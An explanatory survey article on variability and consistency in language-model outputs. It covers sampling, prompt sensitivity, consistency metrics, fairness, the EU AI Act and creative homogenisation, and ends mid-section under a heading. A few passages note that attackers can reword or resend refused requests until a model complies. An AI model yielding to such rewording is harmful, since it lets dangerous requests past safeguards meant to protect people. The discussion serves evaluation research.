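# When AI language models should vary their answers and when they should be consistent under small prompt changes

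## How a model's answers vary and how the variation is measured

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. It can give different answers to the same prompt sent twice, or to two prompts that differ only by a comma or a synonym. This variation is usually welcome to someone who wants ideas for a short story, but not to someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together, or to a developer who needs the model to refuse dangerous requests every time.

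Research on "consistency" and "robustness" mostly treats variation in a model's answers as a fault, while research on "diversity" mostly treats a lack of variation as the problem. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on consistency from 2019 to 2025. They found no agreed definition of the word, and some of the definitions contradicted each other.

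### From probabilities to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that each token comes next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

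Most systems choose each token by sampling, which means drawing it at random according to the tokens' probabilities. A number called the seed determines the random draws, so fixing it makes a run exactly repeatable in principle. Without a fixed seed, long answers hardly ever recur word for word. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.99 at each of 300 steps, the chance of drawing it every time would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Early draws also affect later ones, so a reply that happens to open with "Yes" tends to go on to argue for yes.

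Developers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 come out as follows (rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 1).

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
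|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, but neither changes the order of the tokens. At T = 0.5 the first token is about 7.4 times as likely as the second, and at T = 2 it is about 1.6 times as likely. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, or temperature zero. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, which is why most applications sample instead.

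Plain sampling has the opposite problem. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens that would be odd in any given place. Each is very unlikely, but together they have enough probability that a long answer will include some of them and become incoherent. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed a remedy now known as top-p sampling. At each step the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9, the first two tokens in the middle row of the table add up to 0.91, so the third is discarded and the first two rise to about 0.73 and 0.27. In the bottom row the first two add up to only 0.81, so all three stay. The set is therefore larger where the model has more reasonable continuations.

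Users cannot always change a model's sampling settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists them as removed for Claude 5 Sonnet, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 5's restrictions on them also apply to Claude Fable 5.

### Base models and post-training

The scores come from training. In the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a document fluently but has not been trained to act as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. Developers usually begin it by training the model to imitate example answers to instructions. They then train it on preferences, using pairs of replies to the same prompt with one marked as better, so that the better kind becomes more probable. Many add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers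 and training raises the probability of those graded highly. Unlike temperature, post-training changes the scores, so it can reorder the tokens as well as sharpen or flatten the distribution. Some developers publish the model after each stage, as with the Olmo 3 family, so researchers can compare a base model with the assistants made from it.

### Three sources of variation

Random sampling is the most familiar reason a model's answers differ, and its effect depends heavily on the model and the task. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted a survey respondent's answers from the same profile ten times, at a temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs and 0 means agreement no better than chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or higher on both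 outcomes tested. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other.

Answers also vary when the prompt changes. A small prompt change is an edit to wording, spelling, order or layout. It preserves meaning if a careful reader would take both versions as the same request. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or scores change under meaning-preserving edits. Most products add a hidden system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before the user's text, so the full prompt can change even when the user's words stay the same. *Dating the Model* (2026) traces some variation in test results to hidden system prompts that insert the current date.

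The system that runs the model is another source of variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the same prompt can get a different completion because the provider processed it in a batch with other users' requests, or because the provider updated the model without changing its name. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove these effects, because the choice of serving software alone shifts the token probabilities, according to *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026).

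If a researcher runs two prompts once each and gets different answers, the difference may come from the wording or from random variation between draws. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by asking 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 samples for every pairing of model and prompt. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, the choice of model for 41%, and repeat draws for 11%; the rest came from particular prompts suiting particular models. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% of the variance, the model for 51%, and repeat draws for 34%. The 36% figure overstates sensitivity to small prompt changes, because only four of the ten prompts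 were minor edits, such as a paraphrase or added typing errors. Five others used different strategies, such as telling the model to take on a creative persona.

### Steady on each wording, different across wordings

Running a prompt many times is not enough to check whether an answer is settled. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene-activity statistics from a lung cancer dataset. For each gene, the table listed an effect size (how much the gene's activity differed between two kinds of tissue) and a measure of the statistical evidence for that difference. The models had to pick, from 127 borderline genes, the 20 most likely to reflect a real difference. Riasat ran each prompt ten times at temperature zero.

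On the basic ranking prompt, each model returned the same 20 genes in all ten runs. Riasat then compared the lists produced by two wordings of the task, dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74, which corresponds to 17 shared genes out of 20. Gemini scored 0.08, or 3 shared genes, and Claude scored 1.00, or all 20. Repeat runs alone would have made Gemini's choice look stable, even though rewording the prompt replaced 17 of its 20 genes.

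The two wordings were not strictly the same request, as Riasat acknowledges. One asked the model to weigh effect size and statistical evidence together, while the other told it to rank mainly by effect size and use the evidence only to break ties. A human analyst might well have changed the list too. Gemini could therefore have changed its list because it followed the new instruction, and Claude could have returned identical lists because it missed the change. Claude's consistency also doesn't suggest accuracy, since on another ranking prompt in the same study it returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table. The study is good evidence that repeat runs of one prompt cannot show how a new wording will affect the answer, but it is weak evidence about how much an answer changes when an edit preserves the prompt's meaning.

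In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models answered multiple-choice questions in their original wording and in five paraphrases. On average, a model gave at least two different answers to between 15% and 30% of the questions, depending on the question set.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, distinguish sampling stability, which is agreement between repeats of one prompt, from perturbation stability, which is agreement between versions of a prompt that differ in details that should not matter. They offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 units of a game currency and a sure payment, and estimated the payment at which each model was indifferent. In the runs on current models, the indifference points of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had a standard deviation of about 0.03 units between repeats and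 did not change across most rewritten versions of the prompt. Claude Opus 5's indifference point had a standard deviation of 0.31 units between repeats and shifted by as much as 0.86 units even among the steadiest 80% of the rewritten versions. Showing the sure payments all together instead of one at a time shifted it by 1.46 units. High stability of both kinds is evidently possible on a simple numerical choice, but it may not be for a story or a borderline refusal.

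### Phrasing, ideas, verdicts and values

It also matters whether two answers differ in phrasing, ideas, verdict or values. Phrasing is the choice of words and layout. Ideas are the content, such as the plot of a story, the claims in an essay or the approach to a proof. A verdict is a decision between a few options, such as yes or no, or answer or refuse. Values are the priorities that a model's answers express, such as the relative importance of honesty and kindness.

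Variety of wording and variety of meaning can change independently, even in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured 16 stories per prompt from an Olmo 3 base model and from a post-trained version of it. The post-trained model scored much higher than the base model on variety of wording (0.80 against 0.23) but much lower on variety of meaning (0.20 against 0.54).

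A model's verdict can likewise stay the same while its wording changes, as when it refuses a request twenty times in different words. Values are harder to identify because no single answer shows them fully. Someone who puts honesty first may criticise a friend's business plan but keep quiet about a stranger's haircut, so verdicts can differ even though the person's values haven't changed. Novikova and colleagues describe moral consistency as holding non-contradictory moral values across situations, which a researcher can only infer from many answers. A changed verdict on a reworded question is better evidence of unstable values when the rewording leaves the situation unchanged.

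### The measures

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which a model's decision changes at least once across repeated or reworded trials. If a model is given ten prompts 20 times each, and it refuses seven of them every time, two of them 19 times and the last one 10 times, the flip rate is 30%. This measure treats a prompt with one stray answer the same as a prompt that splits evenly, so *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) also reports a stability index, the share of runs that agree with the most common decision. In the example, the index would be 1 for the first seven prompts, 0.95 for the next two and 0.5 for the last.

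Flip rates also rise with the number of trials. A model that refuses a given prompt with a probability of 0.95 has about a 23% chance of showing a flip in five runs and about a 64% chance in twenty, so it is risky to compare flip rates from studies that used different numbers of runs. The label can also mislead. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses "prediction flip rate" for how often paraphrasing makes a correct answer wrong or a wrong one correct, and has a different name for the share of questions that draw two or more answers. Flip rates also depend on who or what classifies the replies. When Larsen used other language models to sort replies into refusal, partial help and full help, one model's flip rate was 32% with one judge and 27% with another.

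The simplest measure for test scores is the spread across wordings, which is the highest score minus the lowest. A model that gets 70%, 74% and 81% on three wordings of the same test has a spread of 11 points. The spread never shrinks as a researcher adds wordings, and a single unusual prompt can determine it, which is a reason for Mikaelson and colleagues to report the steadiest 80% separately. The spread can also miss instability entirely, because a model may score 80% on two wordings but get different questions wrong each time. Researchers catch this by comparing answers question by question. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) measures the share of paraphrases that produce the most common answer, so four replies of "Paris" and one of "Lyon" give 0.8. It uses greedy decoding throughout so that random sampling doesn't affect the result.

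Open-ended answers have no fixed options to count, so researchers often measure their embedding similarity. A separate model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts close in meaning get similar lists. A similarity score close to 1 means that two texts have nearly the same meaning. Averaging the scores over all pairs gives one figure for the whole set, so three answers with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 average 0.8. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) applied this method to 42 models, with 20 responses to each of 30 prompts and to four paraphrases of each. The average similarity was 0.82 among responses to a single wording and only slightly lower, 0.78, among responses to different wordings of the same prompt.

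Embedding similarity scores mean little in isolation. Two essays on the same subject will score well above zero however much they differ, and the scale depends on the embedding model. A yes and a no to the same question can also score as similar because they share nearly all their vocabulary. Embedding similarity is therefore a reasonably good way to compare the ideas in answers but a bad way to compare their verdicts. Karouzos and colleagues saw a similar problem on prompts about contested topics. One post-trained model's answers had become much more alike by embedding, yet with a separate test for logical contradiction, the researchers found that the answers still contradicted one another.

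The last measure is the effective number of distinct answers, which Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, borrow from ecology, where it counts species. If answer i makes up a share p_i of the total, the Shannon entropy is H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, and the effective number is exp(H). When K answers are equally common, H equals ln K and the effective number is K, but uneven shares lower it. For example, four answers with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have an entropy of about 0.94 and an effective number of about 2.6, so the model is only about as varied as one that chooses evenly among two or three answers. Because the effective number is a count, doubling it means twice the variety, which is not true of entropy.

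Measuring variation in free text requires deciding when two answers are the same. Wright and colleagues break each response into separate claims and group two claims together when each implies the other. A varied model has many rare answers that a small sample will miss, so comparing samples of equal size understates how much more varied it is than a repetitive model. To correct for this, they estimate how much of each model's full range its sample has covered, then trim the larger samples until the coverage matches.

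## The case for consistent behaviour

People who argue for consistent behaviour want a model's decisions to stay the same under small prompt changes, such as whether it refuses a request or which treatment it recommends. They rarely mind if the wording of its answers varies. They think decisions should rest on reasons, and that adding a comma or swapping in a synonym doesn't give the model a reason to change its decision. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) describes the aim for safety as a model that keeps to its behavioural constraints however people prompt it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the same concern to AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. It argues that users cannot trust an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" correctly but fails on "end my plan".

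### Treating like cases alike

The oldest argument for consistency is about fairness. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links it to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a mathematical condition on systems that classify people, for example by approving or rejecting loans. For any two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

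Here d(x, y) is how much people x and y differ in ways that matter to the task, from 0 to 1. M(x) is the probability distribution over outcomes that the system gives person x, and D is the distance between two such distributions. One choice for D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If the only outcomes are approval and rejection, this is the gap between the two people's chances of approval. If two applicants differ by 0.05 and the first has a 60% chance of approval, the second must have a chance between 55% and 65%.

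Because M gives a distribution over decisions, the condition permits random draws. Two identical applicants may each have a 60% chance of getting a loan and still get different results, but the system may not give one a 60% chance and the other 20%. Two wordings of the same case likewise have a distance of zero, so the model must give each decision the same probability under both. A model that always approves under one wording and always rejects under the other breaks the condition completely.

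Meeting the condition may even require some randomness. If a system always gives the same person the same outcome, D can only be 0 or 1, so any two people with a distance below 1 must get the same decision. A lender with a fixed cut-off score therefore breaks the condition at the cut-off, where nearly identical applicants get opposite decisions. The lender could meet it by making the chance of approval rise gradually with creditworthiness. A language model could likewise become gradually more likely to refuse as requests become more dangerous. That might be fairer to people with borderline requests, but anyone refused could ask again until the model complied.

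A system that gives everyone the same probabilities satisfies the condition, however bad its decisions are. Dwork and colleagues therefore use the condition as a constraint and look for the system with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy it. They regard justifying the distance d as one of the hardest parts of their approach, and suggest that a regulator might set it and the public might debate it.

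The difficulty with language models is deciding which features of a prompt are trivial. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) points out that a system's inputs only represent people, and may do so badly. Two patients with the same illness may describe it differently, and it may be reasonable for a model given only those descriptions to treat the patients differently.

One way to judge whether a feature should affect a model's answers is to compare the model with human experts. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) describes tests that varied the patient's gender, the language style and the format of clinical case descriptions. Gender and language style changed the models' treatment recommendations more than they changed clinicians'. This is fairly good evidence that the models were too sensitive, because clinicians should also have reacted to the style if it had carried important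 medical information. Not every changed recommendation was necessarily a mistake, since some style edits may have hidden or played down clinical details.

### Testing and knowing what to expect

A developer can test a model on perhaps thousands of prompts before releasing it to people who will word their requests in many other ways. If trivial edits can change the model's decisions, good behaviour on the tested wordings is weak evidence that it will behave well on others.

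Rabanser and colleagues borrow this argument from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where certification requires systems to behave consistently and to degrade predictably under stress. They object to judging agents by average success alone. For example, two agents might each complete 90% of their attempts at a set of 100 tasks. The first always succeeds at 90 and always fails at the other ten, while the second has a 90% chance of success at every task. The first agent's owner can learn which ten tasks to give to a person, but the second agent's owner has to check every result.

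Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency distinguishes the two agents. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.64. Using this and eleven other measures on 15 models, they found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy had risen much more.

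Tests can predict how often a model will fail in use even if small prompt changes alter its answers. If the test prompts are a representative sample of real ones and 1% of the answers are harmful, about 1% of answers in use should be harmful too, even if nobody can predict which. Stability matters more when a representative sample is impossible, for instance because attackers choose their wording to exploit the model. It also matters when failures are rare, because a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a failure.

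Users and overseers also need to know what a model will do. Novikova and colleagues warn that inconsistent answers can give people conflicting information on medical, legal or financial decisions. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. They also want agents to take similar steps each time they repeat a task, because varying steps make it harder to audit compliance. They accept that such consistency may be undesirable in open-ended creative work.

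Consistency is only one way to make a model predictable. A model that gives different answers may still be useful if it reports its confidence accurately, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Novikova and colleagues note that visible inconsistency may also help by leading users to check answers instead of relying on them too heavily, whereas someone who gets the same answer five times may stop checking even if it is wrong.

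### Rare failures over many tries

Even a low failure rate can be dangerous if a model gets many chances to fail. If each try fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If failures are independent, a model with a 1% failure rate has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten tries and a 63% chance in a hundred. Keeping that chance to 1% over a hundred tries would require a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging hides this problem. An agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% would score very well.

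The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when someone repeats a single prompt. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every prompt fails occasionally or that a few prompts fail often. The table compares three models with the same average. The middle column assumes that someone picks one prompt at random and repeats it a hundred times.

| How the 1% average arises | Chance of a failure when one prompt is repeated 100 times | Chance of a failure across 100 different prompts |
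|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 63% | 63% |
| One prompt in 10 fails 10% of the time | 10% | 63% |
| One prompt in 100 fails every time | 1% | 63% |

Consistency on each prompt therefore protects against someone who keeps resending a refused request. This matters in practice because models sometimes change their decision between repeats, as Larsen's flip rates show. But consistency offers no protection across many users with different requests, where the chance of at least one failure is 63% in all three cases. It also doesn't help much against an attacker who can reword the request, unless the model treats the new wordings the same way.

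Every row also has the same expected failure rate, one per hundred tries, but in the bottom row the failures are concentrated on a few prompts. If one of those prompts extracts dangerous instructions, anyone who copies it will succeed on the first attempt. If one is a common medical question, everyone who asks it will get the same bad advice. Random failures would harm fewer of those people, and asking again might expose the error.

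### Consistent mistakes

A perfectly consistent model that gets something wrong will get it wrong every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how common such errors are. For each factual question, they took a model's greedy answer and 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning and were wrong. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. All of these models are small or old by current standards, so the trend may not hold for today's best models.

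Self-consistent errors are also harder to detect. Tan and colleagues scored error detectors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On science questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector that looks for disagreement between samples scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. This drop was almost inevitable, because self-consistent errors involve no disagreement to find. More worryingly, a detector trained on the model's internal activity also did worse on them, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.92 on errors that varied.

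Checking an answer against a different model may catch more errors than running the same model again. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated its errors across runs. Consistency training, which rewards a model for giving matching answers to different wordings of a question, could reinforce a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

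Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) report in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that more consistent models were more prone to clinical mistakes. They measured whether a model applies a concept the same way when it produces something and when it later judges what it produced. Their 12 tests covered ten models and 491 concepts. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. In another, Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and then denied that the line had all of them.

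For the clinical part, Mancoridis and Hitzig used 215 mistakes that physicians had confirmed, sorted under 49 medical concepts such as asthma and triage. For each model and concept, they calculated the share of these mistakes that the model repeated and related it to the model's consistency on that concept, adjusting for its accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions. Across 440 pairs of model and concept, a rise of one standard deviation in consistency went with about 26% higher odds of repeating a mistake (coefficient 1.12; p = 0.036 after allowing for similarities within each model and each concept).

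When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model only with itself, the coefficient fell to 0.15 and was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.66), so a model was not noticeably more prone to mistakes on the concepts it applied more consistently. The result therefore rests on differences between at most ten models, which also differ in many other ways, and is weaker than the 440 pairings suggest. The study is also observational, so it cannot show that consistency causes mistakes.

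Much of the association depends on a single test, in which a model has to give a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then recognise that the reasoning is incomplete. Without this test, the coefficient drops to 0.62 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). The direction of the association is also puzzling, because many of the triage mistakes were omissions, such as missing safety warnings, and a model that is good at spotting incomplete reasoning might be expected to make fewer of them. One possible explanation is that some models tend to answer "yes" to whatever they are asked, which counts as consistency on this test. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency.

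The study measures whether a model agrees with its own earlier output, which is different from prompt sensitivity. A model could agree with itself and still change its advice when a patient makes a spelling mistake. The study is a reason not to choose a model for its self-agreement alone, or to rely on a model to check its own work. It is not evidence that making a model's decisions steadier across wordings would make it less safe.

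### Consistency in the EU AI Act

European law has a consistency requirement, but it is looser than these arguments call for. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". High-risk systems include AI used in medical devices and in decisions about credit or university admission. Article 15 does not apply to a general-purpose language model as such.

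In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out that the Act neither defines consistent performance nor specifies how to measure it. They suggest it could mean low variance over time in a metric such as accuracy. On that reading, a system that was 90% accurate every month would comply with this part of the Act even if small changes in wording determined which applicants it wrongly rejected.

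Another paragraph of Article 15 is more relevant to prompt sensitivity. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Nolte and colleagues interpret this as covering unintentional causes, which would presumably include an applicant's typing errors. They place deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards under the Act's cybersecurity rules.

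None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it deals with quality management.

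## The case for varied output

People who argue for varied output mostly worry about what happens when many people use the same model. A suggested plot may improve one writer's story, but if the model suggests much the same plot to thousands of writers, their stories grow more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. Writers cannot detect this from their own work alone, so researchers have to compare stories by many writers.

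### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher on novelty and 9.0% higher on usefulness than stories by people who worked alone. Usefulness here meant how well a story suited its readers and how publishable it was. Writers with low scores on a word-association test of creativity gained the most.

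The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story's embedding similarity to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI-generated idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores for stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases are about a tenth of the normal range. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma in which each writer does better by using the model, but readers get a narrower range of stories.

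For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 writers, who produced 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with the base model GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had post-trained on human feedback. Each model supplied roughly a third of the text in the essays written with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the key points of essays on the same topic was 0.154 for people working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. The writers' own passages were as varied as when they worked alone, so the sameness came from the text that InstructGPT added.

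The significance test probably overstates the certainty because it treats the essays' scores as independent, when each score depends on the other essays on the same topic. A test based on reshuffling the data also showed fewer distinct key points in the InstructGPT essays.

*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared brainstorming with ChatGPT to brainstorming with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down". It analysed ideas from 33 people, who spent eight minutes on each problem, such as making a stuffed toy more fun to play with. Everyone used ChatGPT for half of the problems and the cards for the other half. With ChatGPT, people's ideas were closer to the average of everyone's ideas (a distance of 0.24, compared with 0.28 with the cards; p = 0.038). But the variety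 within each person's own list was almost the same with both (0.65 and 0.66).

The sample was small, and the group-level result was only just significant. Still, the result fits Anderson and colleagues' explanation that people can see and correct repetition in their own list but cannot see other people's lists.

Users can ask a model for something different. In an article from Knowledge at Wharton, the researcher Lennart Meincke suggests that teams start with human ideas and use several AI models. But people are unlikely to take these steps if they don't know that others are getting the same suggestions. Most participants in Anderson and colleagues' study pasted the task straight into ChatGPT. Those who tried more inventive prompts produced ideas that were no less alike, although a study of this size could easily have missed a difference. The Artificial Hivemind study found that models from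 different companies often give similar answers, so using several models may also help less than it seems.

### Newer experiments and contrary results

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but later research mostly supports their findings. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that using AI made people's work slightly more similar. The effect was statistically significant, and it was stronger when the task constrained what people could write about. A conference paper on the review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. Very roughly, this means that a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece would be more typical than a randomly chosen unaided one about 59% of the time. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity*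 (2025), estimated a much larger effect of 0.863, but from only six results that varied widely.

The effect depends on which part of the work people give to AI. For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), Dong and Yakura had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Among native English speakers, the average similarity of a metaphor to the rest of its pool was 0.42 without AI and 0.46 when GPT-4o suggested metaphors. It was 0.43 when people thought of their own metaphor and GPT-4o only helped to explain it, not significantly different from working alone. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, both AI groups were more uniform than people working alone. Help with the explanations therefore seems to have made people express their ideas more similarly without making the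 ideas less varied.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, found something similar when they split story writing into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and varied who did each stage. Stories made entirely by AI were more creative but less varied than stories made entirely by people. When a person did the planning and AI did the rest, the stories were more varied than the all-AI ones and just as creative. When a person did the revising, the stories were also more varied, but less creative. Each arrangement had only about two dozen complete stories, so the exact ranking of the roles is uncertain.

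The human-planned stories suggest that variety need not lower quality. The objection that variety is worthless when it lowers quality is still a good reason not to pursue it by adding noise. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* that an untrained model can produce highly varied but useless text. Dong and Yakura found a milder version of this problem when they asked models to imitate their human writers. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2.0 exceeded the level of variety at which the other settings had levelled off, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

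In some experiments, AI has increased variety rather than reducing it. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) showed more than 800 people example ideas, then asked them for a creative use for an everyday object. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, people's ideas were more varied as a group but individually no more creative. The comparison group saw ideas from earlier participants and may have copied them, whereas Doshi and Hauser's comparison group worked alone. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), groups that mixed people and AI started out with less varied stories than AI-only groups but ended up with the most varied.

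A formula from Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, helps to explain how both kinds of result are possible. They define diversity as the average difference between two pieces of work drawn at random from the pool. If a share x of people use the same AI system, the diversity of the pool is

D(x) = (1 − x)² D_H + x² D_A + 2x(1 − x) D_HA

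Here D_H is the average difference between two unaided pieces, D_A is the average difference between two AI-assisted pieces, and D_HA is the average difference between one of each. Suppose that D_H is 0.6, D_A is 0.3 and D_HA is 0.7, so AI-assisted pieces resemble one another but differ from what people write alone. Diversity rises from 0.60 to 0.62 when a fifth of people use the system, because their pieces differ from the unaided majority. It falls to about 0.58 when half use it and to 0.30 when everyone does. A small trial could therefore find a benefit that disappears once the system becomes popular.

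Nguyen and colleagues ran experiments on short stories and scientific hypotheses. As more people used the AI system, average quality rose but diversity generally fell. Diversity fell most in a simulation where users copied the model's answers unchanged. For example, when asked why stars might be disappearing from the night sky, the model repeatedly answered with some form of drifting dark matter, while people suggested a cloud, energy-stealing aliens and an artist erasing an illusion.

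The narrowing may also continue after people stop using AI. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who had seen strategies written by a language model kept producing more similar ideas after the help ended.

### Finding one good answer

Variety can also help someone who needs only one answer. A common way to get better results from a model is to sample many attempts at a problem and keep one that works. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one solution. If the model makes essentially the same attempt every time, the chance stays at 10%.

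Groups of people can benefit in the same way. Dong and Yakura cite 2004 work by Hong and Page in which groups of varied problem solvers outperformed groups chosen for individual ability. The varied groups did better because people who think about a problem differently look for solutions in different places.

This argument depends on the user being able to recognise a good answer. A programmer can run ten versions of a program against a set of tests and keep one that passes. A patient with ten different treatment plans has no such test, and may be worse off than with one plan that is usually right.

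When people can pick the best idea from a set, the quality of that idea matters more than the average. Dong and Yakura argue that AI-supplied ideas mainly help the weakest work. Among non-native English speakers, AI suggestions improved ratings for novelty and surprise only in the bottom fifth of the distribution. The evidence is weaker for native speakers, whose ratings rose by 7.5 points out of 100 near the bottom but also by 4.5 points near the top.

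### Contested questions

If a model always argues for one side of a question such as whether voting should be compulsory, it may give millions of people the same partial view. Dhingra argues that answers to such questions should cover the range of well-supported positions. A model can do this by giving different views in different replies or by presenting several views in each reply. Presenting several is usually better for the reader, since someone who asks once and gets a randomly chosen opinion is no better informed than before. This doesn't remove the problem completely, because every reply may leave out the same position.

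Some requests allow only one possibility per reply. A short story about a surgeon may have only one surgeon, and the model has to give that character a particular identity. Dhingra describes research showing that models given such open requests tend to default to majority groups, so that people from other groups almost disappear from the output as a whole. Each story may be reasonable on its own, and only variation between stories can correct the pattern.

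### When many institutions use one model

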